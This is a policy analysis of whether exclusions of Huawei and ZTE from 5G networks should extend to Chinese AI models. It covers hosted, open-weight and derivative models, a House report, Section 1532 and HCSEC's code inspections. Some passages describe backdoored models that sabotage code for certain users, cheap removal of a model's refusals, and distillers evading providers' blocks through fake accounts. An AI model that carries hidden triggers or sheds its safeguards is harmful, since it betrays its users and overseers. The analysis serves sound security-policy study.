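# Applying 5G supplier exclusions to foreign AI models

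## What the 5G exclusions were and why they are proposed for AI models

Between 2018 and 2020, several governments, including Australia, the United States and Britain, decided that certain companies should not supply their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. The main targets were Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers whose equipment was cheap and worked well. The governments restricted these companies because they judged that the Chinese state could make them help it. Few of the decisions were based on a fault found in a particular product. A trusted-supplier regime is a set of rules that admits or excludes a product according to who supplies it, sometimes along with tests of the product. A high-risk vendor is a supplier that a government restricts because it thinks a hostile state is too likely to use that supplier.

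Since 2025, lawmakers, mainly in the United States, have wanted to treat AI models from China in the same way, and some exclusions are already in place. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned technology from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Wider proposals would extend to government contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Supporters base their case on the experience with telecom suppliers.

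### Why a network supplier keeps access after the sale

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the masts and base stations that connect phones by radio, and a national operator runs many thousands of them. The core network consists of the central systems that identify subscribers, track where their phones are, and route calls and data. A problem at one base station affects a neighbourhood, but someone who controls the core can watch or disable the whole network. Operators' engineers use management software to configure and restart equipment in both parts remotely, and an intruder in that software could reach a large share of the base stations at once.

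Much of this equipment is software running on hardware, and the manufacturer issues new software releases for as long as the equipment is in service. The operator usually cannot read the source code, so it installs these releases largely on trust. The manufacturer's engineers may also log in remotely to diagnose faults, and some operators pay the manufacturer to run parts of the network.

A clean inspection covers only the release that the inspectors saw. A supplier under orders from its government could later send out a harmful update, misuse its maintenance access, or stop sending repairs and spare parts. None of this requires a flaw in the equipment on the day of purchase, so a clean test result was not enough for the governments that chose exclusion.

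### The exclusions, 2012 to 2026

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The House intelligence committee warns that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatens American networks. Small and rural carriers go on buying it. |
| August 2018 | Australia shuts suppliers that answer to a foreign government out of its 5G networks. Congress bars federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and later from contracting with companies that use it. |
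| May 2019 | The US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, so that American firms need a licence to sell to it. |
| January 2020 | Britain caps the share of high-risk vendors and keeps them out of the core. The EU publishes a "toolbox" that advises member states to do something similar. |
| March 2020 | Congress orders a public list of equipment that endangers national security and sets up a programme to reimburse smaller carriers for removing it. |
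| July 2020 | Britain goes further and orders Huawei out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027. |
| November 2022 | The US communications regulator stops authorising new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale. |
| July 2024 | Germany agrees with its operators on a phased removal from 5G networks. |
| December 2024 | Congress raises the money for removal to about $5 billion. |
| January 2026 | The European Commission proposes to make restrictions on high-risk suppliers binding across the EU. |

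The United States began the exclusions earliest but has not finished them. In August 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that Chinese telecom firms had kept footholds in American networks despite the federal measures.

### How a foreign model reaches its users

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they give away as open weights and also sell as a service at prices meant to undercut American rivals.

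A model from such a developer can reach users by three routes. With a hosted model, the user visits a website or app, or connects software to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), and every question goes to the provider. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and runs them on machines it chooses, often rented from an American cloud company. With a derivative model, another company takes the weights, trains them further or compresses them, and sells the result inside its own product, perhaps under a new name. Buyers may not know where the model came from. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network equipment company Cisco that found a country-of-origin label can hide what a model was built on and what behaviour it inherited.

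### Four harms an exclusion may aim at

Supporters of exclusion have several harms in mind when they speak of "the risk" of Chinese models, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar concern is that a foreign state will obtain users' data. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", in a report that CyberScoop covered. The concern arises because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. It applies to text that reaches the company. Model weights are a file of numbers, and when they run on a server in Ohio, that server's operator controls what data leaves it.

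A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word or a context. For instance, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one named organisation. Moving the model to an American server does not remove the backdoor. American critics often raise this fear, but 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), a Chinese article that drew on the *South China Morning Post*, noted that there is so far no evidence that such backdoors are widespread.

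A model can also be weak or politically slanted even if no one meant to harm its users. Remler notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values". Training a model to satisfy a censor may have side effects. *America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026) mentions tests in which Chinese models wrote worse code for users who seemed to come from politically marginalised groups. Sabotage or clumsy training could cause this, and an investigator may not be able to tell which from the output alone.

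The final concern is dependence on a supplier that can withdraw. The two ways of supplying a model differ most here, because a developer can close a hosted service overnight but cannot take back weights that a customer has already copied.

| Harm | Hosted by the developer | Downloaded weights | Derivative in another firm's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches a foreign state | Yes | Largely no, if the user or a trusted host runs the model | Depends on where the product's maker runs it |
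| Planted backdoor | Yes, and the developer can add one later | Yes, if it was there at release | Possibly; further training may or may not remove it |
| Unintended weakness or bias | Yes | Yes, though the user can test and retrain | Yes, and the buyer may not know to look |
| Supply cut off | Yes, at once | Only for later versions and new licence terms | Indirectly, through the product's maker |

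Only the hosted service raises all four harms in full, and it most resembles a telecom contract. The case for excluding downloaded weights rests mainly on backdoors and weaknesses, the two harms that somebody has to look for inside the model.

### The House report of November 2026

*Beijing's AI Playbook* is the fullest official statement of the case for exclusion. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China published it jointly on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the inquiry behind it in April with letters to Airbnb, the rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Over seven months the committees collected documents and briefings from the three companies, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies,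 industry and academics.

The companies drew attention partly through their own public statements. Airbnb's chief executive had said that his firm was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that the chairmen gave this remark as their main reason for concern. A DoorDash founder had announced on social media that adding Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, improved DoorDash's automated code review. A firm that used the same models without saying so publicly would have been much harder to find.

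According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, but that threshold is so low that the count is a poor measure of scale. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so tracing payments to Chinese developers would not have revealed that the companies used these models. The committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company runs the models on American servers.

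Anysphere took the derivative route by building Composer 2, the flagship model it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The committees presented all three companies as examples of a wider risk. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news account that covers about the first twenty of the report's fifty pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the companies had broken a law.

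The committees reached five findings, for which Bot Mutiny gives most of the figures:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading public repository over the preceding year. (Downloads are a rough measure: one copy may sit unused or serve millions of customers.)
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. In the ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
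3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models. Three US security agencies had concluded in September that six Chinese developers practised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, on an industrial scale. American data-labelling firms also reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.
4. Beijing uses open-weight releases deliberately to make other countries depend on Chinese AI, and has begun to collect on the investment. Some new licences oblige large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.
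5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss how they behave. The committees cited research in which some models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. They also cited an assessment that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that about $4,400 of work cut its refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

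The Zhipu evidence is alarming, but it concerns attackers, who will download the model regardless of American procurement rules. Similarly, excluding Chinese models from Airbnb's help desk would not have prevented the breaches at South Korean banks that the chairmen describe in their foreword, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that relied on a DeepSeek model. The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other commercial models. The tenders are relevant to how close the developers are to the military, but since anyone can download these models, the military's use of one does not show that an American company's copy is unsafe.

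The chairmen make twelve recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. The proposals closest to the 5G exclusions would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models, data and software components inside an AI product. The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative. They asked the administration to give its developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their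 products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. That week, the administration was considering a milder requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

By the chairmen's account, the warning about Huawei and ZTE came in 2012, carriers kept buying the companies' equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay $5 billion to have it removed. They expect the same to happen with AI and to be harder to reverse, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They concede that tracing the results is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment". They give this as a reason to act early, but it is also a problem for the ban they propose, because the government can enforce a ban only on models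 it can find.

Krejsa and colleagues, who include former officials of the Biden and first Trump administrations, draw a different lesson from the same history. They argue that US warnings about Huawei won sympathy abroad but changed few purchases, because the bans came after the equipment was installed and the Western alternative cost too much. They would put the effort into affordable open models, including non-American ones such as those from the French company Mistral. This is compatible with an exclusion at home, but it suggests that few other countries will follow unless they have a cheap substitute.

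The strongest objection to extending the exclusions to AI models is that a company that downloads Qwen has no continuing tie to Alibaba, whereas governments excluded Huawei largely because it would keep its access for years after the sale. Alibaba cannot log in to repair or update the downloaded model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. That is a problem for export controls, his subject, but it protects the user, because an order from Beijing next year could not alter or switch off the copy that Airbnb runs today. Models also look easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, and that the slowest, a model embedded in a larger system, might take six months. British operators had more than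 seven years to remove Huawei's equipment.

That objection seems right for a copy that is never updated. But companies tend to want the newest version. DoorDash's founder praised Kimi K2.6 in early July 2026, and Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. A customer that follows each release gets new weights from the same supplier every few months. This begins to resemble receiving telecom updates, with the large difference that the customer chooses when to update and can test first. A backdoor that the developer planted before release would also work without later access. The objection doesn't apply to hosted services, since the developer can change the model whenever it likes and sees everything that users send.

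## Judging the supplier by its owners, its home state's law and its conduct

Governments that excluded Huawei had to explain why they trusted it less than Ericsson or Nokia, whose equipment also has flaws and needs years of updates. They relied on non-technical criteria, which are facts about a company and its home country that inspecting the equipment would not reveal. American lawmakers now use similar criteria to choose which AI developers to ban.

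### Four sets of criteria, 2019 to 2026

The earliest shared statement came from a conference in Prague in May 2019, where officials from 32 countries met representatives of the EU and NATO. The Czech hosts published the conclusions as the Prague Proposals, which are non-binding and name no company. The proposals advise governments to consider how easily a foreign state could influence a supplier, and to look at that state's form of government and its agreements on cybersecurity, cybercrime and data protection. They also recommend that suppliers be open about their owners and financing, and that customers be able to find out where components and software come from.

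Britain's National Cyber Security Centre turned such principles into a working definition of a high-risk vendor in January 2020. The NCSC (2020) told operators that it considers a vendor's scale in British and foreign networks, the quality and openness of its engineering, its past behaviour, and its ability to keep supplying. It also considers ownership and location: how much influence the home state has, formally or informally, whether that state could mount cyberattacks on Britain, and whether its security laws allow it to direct the company in ways that conflict with British law. The list is not exhaustive, and the NCSC warned operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese.

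Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave five reasons for classing Huawei as a high-risk vendor. The company already had a large share of the British market, Chinese law could compel it to harm Britain, and China had a record of cyberattacks on British interests. Inspectors at a dedicated British centre had reported that its engineering was poor and its processes opaque. American sanctions also threatened its future supplies. Only the point about engineering came from examining products. Huawei's market share and the American sanctions made relying on the company riskier, regardless of whether Beijing would misuse it.

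The EU's toolbox for 5G security followed a day after the British advice. It drew on a joint risk assessment, finished by the member states in October 2019, that listed four factors that make foreign interference more likely: close links between the supplier and its government, a home legal system without democratic checks, the supplier's ownership, and the state's ability to apply pressure by other means, including through the place of manufacture. The toolbox was voluntary, and governments used it unevenly. Sweden adopted binding exclusions and France required security permits, but many states relied mainly on guidance (Kara, 2026, *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*). Agence Europe reported that the EU commissioner who presented the replacement law said excluding high-risk suppliers "does not work on a voluntary basis".

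The European Commission proposed that replacement, a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, on 20 January 2026. According to *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it defines a non-technical risk as the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier, potentially disrupting services, compromising products or extracting data. The EU would first identify the important digital assets in 18 sectors, from energy and banking to food and research. The Commission could then designate countries or individual companies, and finally impose measures ranging from disclosure duties to bans.

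| | Prague Proposals (2019) | UK criteria (2020) | EU toolbox (2020) | EU draft law (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | Form of government; international agreements | Influence on the vendor; capacity for cyberattacks; conflicting laws | Links to the supplier; democratic checks; means of pressure | Laws on data access and reporting of flaws; legal remedies; record of cyberattacks |
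| Ownership | Should be transparent | Part of the assessment | Part of the assessment | Control by a listed country, or by a company or national from it |
| Company's conduct and quality | Past wrongdoing; use of accepted standards | Past behaviour; engineering quality | Product quality and security practices | Little weight |
| Supply | Several suppliers preferred | Resilience; market share | Ability to keep supplying | Dependence on the supplier |
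| Legal force | None | Advice, with statutory powers from 2021 | None | Binding, if adopted |

The draft law goes furthest in judging a supplier by its country rather than by the company itself. Article 100 would let the Commission list a country for reasons such as laws that require companies to report security flaws to the state in advance, a lack of legal remedies, and official support or tolerance for hackers. China has had such a reporting law since 2021, which gives makers of network products 48 hours to tell the industry ministry about flaws. Under Article 104, suppliers with links to a listed country would generally count as high-risk. A supplier could ask for an exemption, but it would need clear evidence that the state could not exert undue influence over it, which is hard for any company to prove about its own government.

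CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, another law firm's commentary, objects that the draft judges the safety of a country instead of the safety of a component, and that outsiders cannot predict or check the result. National decisions of this kind often rest on classified intelligence, and EU institutions see little of it. China made a harsher complaint at the World Trade Organization in June, calling the criteria unreasonable and arbitrary, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). China's objection was predictable, but the Dutch government's carries more weight because the Netherlands would help apply the law. The Dutch justice minister told parliament the same month that the criteria and procedures were not clear or detailed enough, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands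 up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026).

The critics have some legal support. In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave her opinion in an Estonian operator's challenge to limits on Huawei equipment. According to CMS, she said that a government may not act on general suspicion of a country or its suppliers, and must consider what the equipment does, where it sits and how much the service depends on it. The judges need not follow her opinion, but her test would be hard to reconcile with an automatic ban on every supplier from a listed country.

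EU governments have since dropped the power to list countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation, according to reports in late November and early December 2026 that all draw on Politico. Huawei could still face restrictions as an individual company, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat. The Parliament still has an equal say with the governments on the law, according to its *Cybersecurity Act 2*. The governments also want more flexibility in the proposed 36-month limit for removing equipment from mobile networks, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Hogan Lovells expected the law to be adopted in 2027 at the earliest.

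### What Chinese law can compel

The NCSC argued in one line that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows Beijing to order Huawei to act in a way that harms Britain. Article 7 of that law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations.

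Lawyers disagree about what "support" includes. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm. It argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to make a manufacturer plant backdoors or spyware, and that the intelligence law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. On this reading, a company must help with lawful requests, such as requests for records it holds, but need not sabotage its own products. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered in 2019 that the exact wording hardly matters, because a legal limit protects a company only if it can refuse an order and win in court, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

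Clarke seems right that a Chinese company could not rely much on the text of the law. But his argument also makes the law weaker evidence. If Beijing can apply pressure without legal authority, it could do so before 2017, and it can do so to anyone with staff, relatives or factories in China. Ericsson and Nokia have both manufactured there. On this reasoning, the criterion no longer cleanly separates Huawei from its competitors, and a government has to compare how exposed each supplier is.

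Democracies also compel companies to assist them. American law lets the government require communications providers to hand over foreigners' messages, and a 2018 Australian law lets ministers order companies to build new means of access. Independent courts can enforce limits on those powers, so the case against Chinese suppliers depends heavily on China's lack of such courts and does not require proof that Beijing has used its power. No order to sabotage an exported product has become public, but one probably would not, because companies must keep such orders secret.

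Even on the narrow reading of the law, the home state might lawfully order an AI developer to hand over what users type into a hosted model. An order to plant a backdoor in a model's weights before release would have a disputed legal basis. After release, the developer could still tell the intelligence services about weaknesses it knew of in a model that others were already running.

### Lists of banned suppliers and lists of approved ones

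The American communications regulator publishes a list of companies whose equipment it considers a security threat. Any company not on the list can sell its equipment, including a new manufacturer that no official has examined. The government therefore has to notice a supplier, build a case against it and keep track of its subsidiaries and name changes.

India reversed the burden by requiring approval in advance. Since 15 June 2021, its telecom operators have been allowed to connect new equipment only if it is a "trusted product" from a "trusted source". Operators submit vendor and product details through a government portal, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator decides with the approval of a committee chaired by the deputy national security adviser. The committee includes two members from industry and an independent expert. The rule did not require operators to replace equipment already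 installed or end existing maintenance contracts. The government may also keep a list of barred sources, but it hardly needs one because it can exclude a company by never approving it. This avoids a public accusation and leaves the company with no stated reasons to contest.

A supplier that nobody has assessed can therefore sell freely in the United States but cannot sell new telecom equipment in India. The EU's country list would have presumed that unassessed suppliers were risky if they came from a listed country and acceptable otherwise. Without it, the EU has only a list of banned suppliers, so a new Chinese company can sell until the Commission makes a case against it.

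An approving authority also needs criteria for approval. *Trusted ICT Vendors*, an article from the American telecom trade association TIA, presents trusted suppliers as a foundation for AI and recommends criteria that experts drew up for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2020. The criteria include headquarters in a democratic country with independent courts, transparent ownership and finances, regular outside assessment, and prompt repair of security flaws. A Chinese company fails the headquarters criterion regardless of its conduct. A small American AI developer might also fail, because it has never paid for an outside assessment.

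Requiring approval suited telecom partly because a handful of manufacturers make most of the world's base stations. The leading public repository of AI models holds more than two million, many of them modified copies uploaded by individuals and small companies. A defence ministry could approve a dozen models and forbid the rest, but applying that rule to a whole economy would stop a great deal of harmless work while officials reviewed models. A list of banned developers would miss most modified copies of their models unless it also covered derivatives.

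### Section 1532, clause by clause

Congress chose a ban list for the US military in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The list names one family of companies, and the defence secretary can extend the ban. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

Congress named DeepSeek in the definition of "covered artificial intelligence" instead of setting a test that the company could pass or fail. The definition covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek develops. It also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20 percent.

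Several of these words are vague. The law firm Freshfields' briefing *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) singles out "successor" and "supported by". If "successor" just means DeepSeek's next model, it adds nothing, since the clause already covers anything DeepSeek develops. If it means models that other companies build on DeepSeek's, that reading fits badly with the words "developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", which appear to apply to the whole phrase. The 20 percent threshold may matter little, because "funded by" has no minimum. A start-up in which High Flyer invested in exchange for a 5 percent stake would seem to fall under the ban anyway.

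The section then imposes three duties:

1. The secretary had 30 days from enactment to require the removal of covered AI from the department's systems and devices.
2. Within the same 30 days, the secretary had to *consider* guidance that would also remove AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company" if he found that it posed a risk to national security. A company meets this wider definition if it is on the Commerce Department's screening list or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, has its legal home in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is under foreign ownership, control or influence from one of those countries that nobody has mitigated.
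3. Contractors may not use covered AI in performing a contract with the department. If the secretary issues the wider guidance, they must also stop using whatever AI it names.

Section 1532 contains a mandatory ban and an optional one, and readers often miss the difference. Without further action by the secretary, the section does not prohibit a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen on a Pentagon contract. Freshfields combines the two definitions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) likewise describes a general ban on AI from the four countries, which the section's text does not support.

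The contractor's duty also applies only to work on the contract. A firm whose engineers may not use DeepSeek to write code for the Pentagon may still use it to draft advertisements, though many firms will find it simpler to ban it everywhere. Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make contractors certify compliance, which would expose them to fraud claims if they were wrong, and thinks subcontractors should prepare for the same demand.

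The secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case for scientifically valid research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counter-terrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations, or for "mission critical functions". The waiver for testing is sensible, since the military cannot study DeepSeek's models without running them. The waiver for mission critical functions could cover almost anything. When granting a waiver, the secretary must take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, but section 1532 does not require him to tell Congress.

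A separate section of the same act requires the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from intelligence systems. Both provisions apply to the company by name, regardless of what any particular model does.

### Distillation as evidence of conduct

Most of the case against Chinese AI developers concerns what Beijing could make them do, but the advisory on distillation that the House committees cited is evidence of the developers' own conduct. The National Security Agency (NSA) published it on 8 September 2026 with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accused six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu).

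According to the advisory, as reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, DeepSeek drew on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, two of Google's Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of Grok, while Moonshot drew on 18 American models. Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies hid the traffic by opening fraudulent accounts, sending requests through resellers that strip out identifying details, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies concluded that this broke the American companies' terms of use, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The Chinese embassy rejected the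 accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

Under the British criteria this would count as past behaviour. A company that opens false accounts to get around a supplier's rules gives its own customers some reason to doubt its word. The conduct is weaker evidence about the company's link to the state. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them. Commercial motives are enough to explain the conduct, because distillation saves a developer time and money. The agencies also accept that AI companies distil models for legitimate purposes, and object to the scale and concealment of these campaigns.

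The distillation that the agencies describe is not evidence of a backdoor. It involves requests that the companies sent to American models, while a backdoor would be in the resulting Chinese model. To show that one exists, an investigator would need to find a trigger and the hidden behaviour it sets off, or a record of someone putting it there. A company that uses the Chinese model may have legal or ethical reasons to care that distillation took something from the American developer, but the copying does not make the model disobey the company or leak its data.

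The advisory may make future evidence harder to interpret. The agencies suggest that American providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If a Chinese developer trains a model on those answers, the model could pick up errors from them. An investigator who later found odd behaviour in the model would also have to rule out this cause before accusing the developer of sabotage.

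### Four cases

The table applies the three most detailed tests to four kinds of product. For the EU, it uses the January draft and assumes that the Commission has listed China, which governments no longer want it to do. Under an Indian-style rule for AI, the answer in every row would be that nobody may use the product until an authority approves it.

| Product | UK criteria (2020) | EU draft (January 2026) | Section 1532 |
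|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's hosted service | High risk | High risk | Banned |
| Zhipu's weights, run by the user | High risk as a vendor; unclear for the file | High risk | Allowed unless the secretary acts |
| Product of a Chinese-founded firm now abroad | Depends where it mainly operates | High risk if a Chinese citizen controls it | Allowed unless the secretary finds Chinese control or influence and acts |
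| American product on a Chinese base model | Unclear | High risk if weights count as a component | Allowed if the base is Moonshot's; unclear if it is DeepSeek's |

DeepSeek's own service is the easy case, because the worries about Huawei apply almost unchanged to a model its supplier hosts. But section 1532 is broader than protecting data requires. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own data centres in early 2025, and the ban treats those copies the same as the service in China. The EU draft has a narrower tool that would address only the data problem, by letting the EU forbid operators in critical sectors from sending data to a particular country or having it processed there.

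Zhipu does badly on the criteria for suppliers. It is based in Beijing, Chinese city governments' funds have invested in it, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and the September advisory names it. These facts give the defence secretary two separate grounds for treating it as a covered AI company. But the Entity List does not stop American firms from downloading Zhipu's models, and several of the British criteria, such as continuity of supply, matter less once the user has the weights. The criteria can justify distrust of Zhipu, but a hospital running an old copy of a model on its own server cannot use them to judge whether that copy is dangerous.

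The rules disagree about what makes a company Chinese, which matters for firms that have left China. Manus, which makes an AI agent, had Chinese founders and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The NCSC defines a vendor's home state as the one where it has its headquarters "and/or principally operates", so a firm with its head office in Singapore and most of its engineers in Beijing could have two home states. BIIA's *The next link in supply chain regulation* quotes the EU draft's definition, which covers companies under the control of a citizen of a listed country, wherever they are. That would include a company controlled by an émigré who had cut every tie to Beijing. Section 1532 refers to ownership, control or influence by a covered *nation*, which leaves the secretary to decide whether a founder's passport, family or former investors amount to state influence.

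Moving abroad does not end Beijing's leverage either. When Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export controls. Beijing was still claiming authority over technology developed in China, but that is not evidence that it could make the firm spy on its users.

The American product is the hardest to classify, because each of these rules starts by identifying a supplier and Composer 2 has two. Anysphere is subject to American courts, while Moonshot is not. Section 1532 does not ban the product today. If the secretary issued guidance against Moonshot's AI, lawyers could argue that Anysphere's further training had made Composer 2 a different product with an American developer, or that most of its capabilities still came from Moonshot. Section 1532 has no rule for how much retraining turns one company's model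 into another's. The same doubt already exists for DeepSeek's R1, which the American search company Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship and released as R1 1776 in February 2025.

The EU draft comes closer to an answer, because its telecom rules cover components that contain other components from a high-risk supplier. Under that approach, selling the product under an American brand would not exempt it. But the draft was written for network equipment, and regulators would first have to decide that a set of model weights counts as a component, and that it still does after another company has modified it.

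## Inspecting telecom equipment at the UK's Huawei evaluation centre

For about ten years before it ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, Britain tried to manage the company by inspecting its products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the source code of equipment that British operators used or planned to use. Source code is the text programmers write. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions the equipment runs.

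### Who paid, who inspected and who checked the inspectors

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004 by winning work on BT's network upgrade. In 2010 it agreed with the government to open the evaluation centre, which it owned and fully funded, according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. The staff were British nationals who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sponsored their clearances. The managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, and when he retired in 2015, GCHQ and Huawei chose his successor together.

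The centre struggled to find suitable inspectors. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* records that it received 359 applications between April and December 2015 and recruited eight people. The centre had 25 staff at the end of 2014 and 39 at the end of 2020.

Because Huawei was paying for the inspection of its own products, a parliamentary committee asked in 2013 for closer supervision by GCHQ. The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as his deputy, and the other members included civil servants and people from BT and Vodafone. The chair made the final decision when members disagreed. Each year the Board told the National Security Adviser whether the centre was competent and independent and how far its work had reduced the risk from Huawei's equipment, but it was not asked to certify that any product was free of backdoors.

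Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found only small faults. For example, Huawei's British managers had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's management, and in 2019 Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the government or the operators did.

The centre did two kinds of work. In a product evaluation, inspectors tested one piece of equipment by itself, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they reproduced an operator's network in the laboratory, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. They aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. When they found a flaw, they normally told the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, they delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance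 so that Britain could protect its networks first.

### Binary equivalence

Inspectors prefer to read source code because binaries are very hard to read. But a network runs the binary, and a supplier could show clean source code to the inspectors while shipping a binary made from something else, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out. Binary equivalence is the check against this:

1. The supplier hands over all the source code for a release, with the compiler, other tools and settings that it used.
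2. The inspectors build the software themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the supplier's official release and with the copy installed in the network.
4. They trace each difference to its cause. Some builds record the time or a folder name, which changes the file but not what the software does. A missing source file or an unexplained block of instructions is a reason to stop.

The binary built from the reviewed source code can differ from the one installed on the masts, as long as the inspectors can explain every difference. Without this check, a favourable review applies only to the source code in Banbury, and nobody knows whether the masts run that code.

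The centre first attempted the check in 2011 but could not do it. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code, extracted to match the features that British operators had bought. Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, and the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more code than before. The inspectors had therefore been working from incomplete source code for at least six years.

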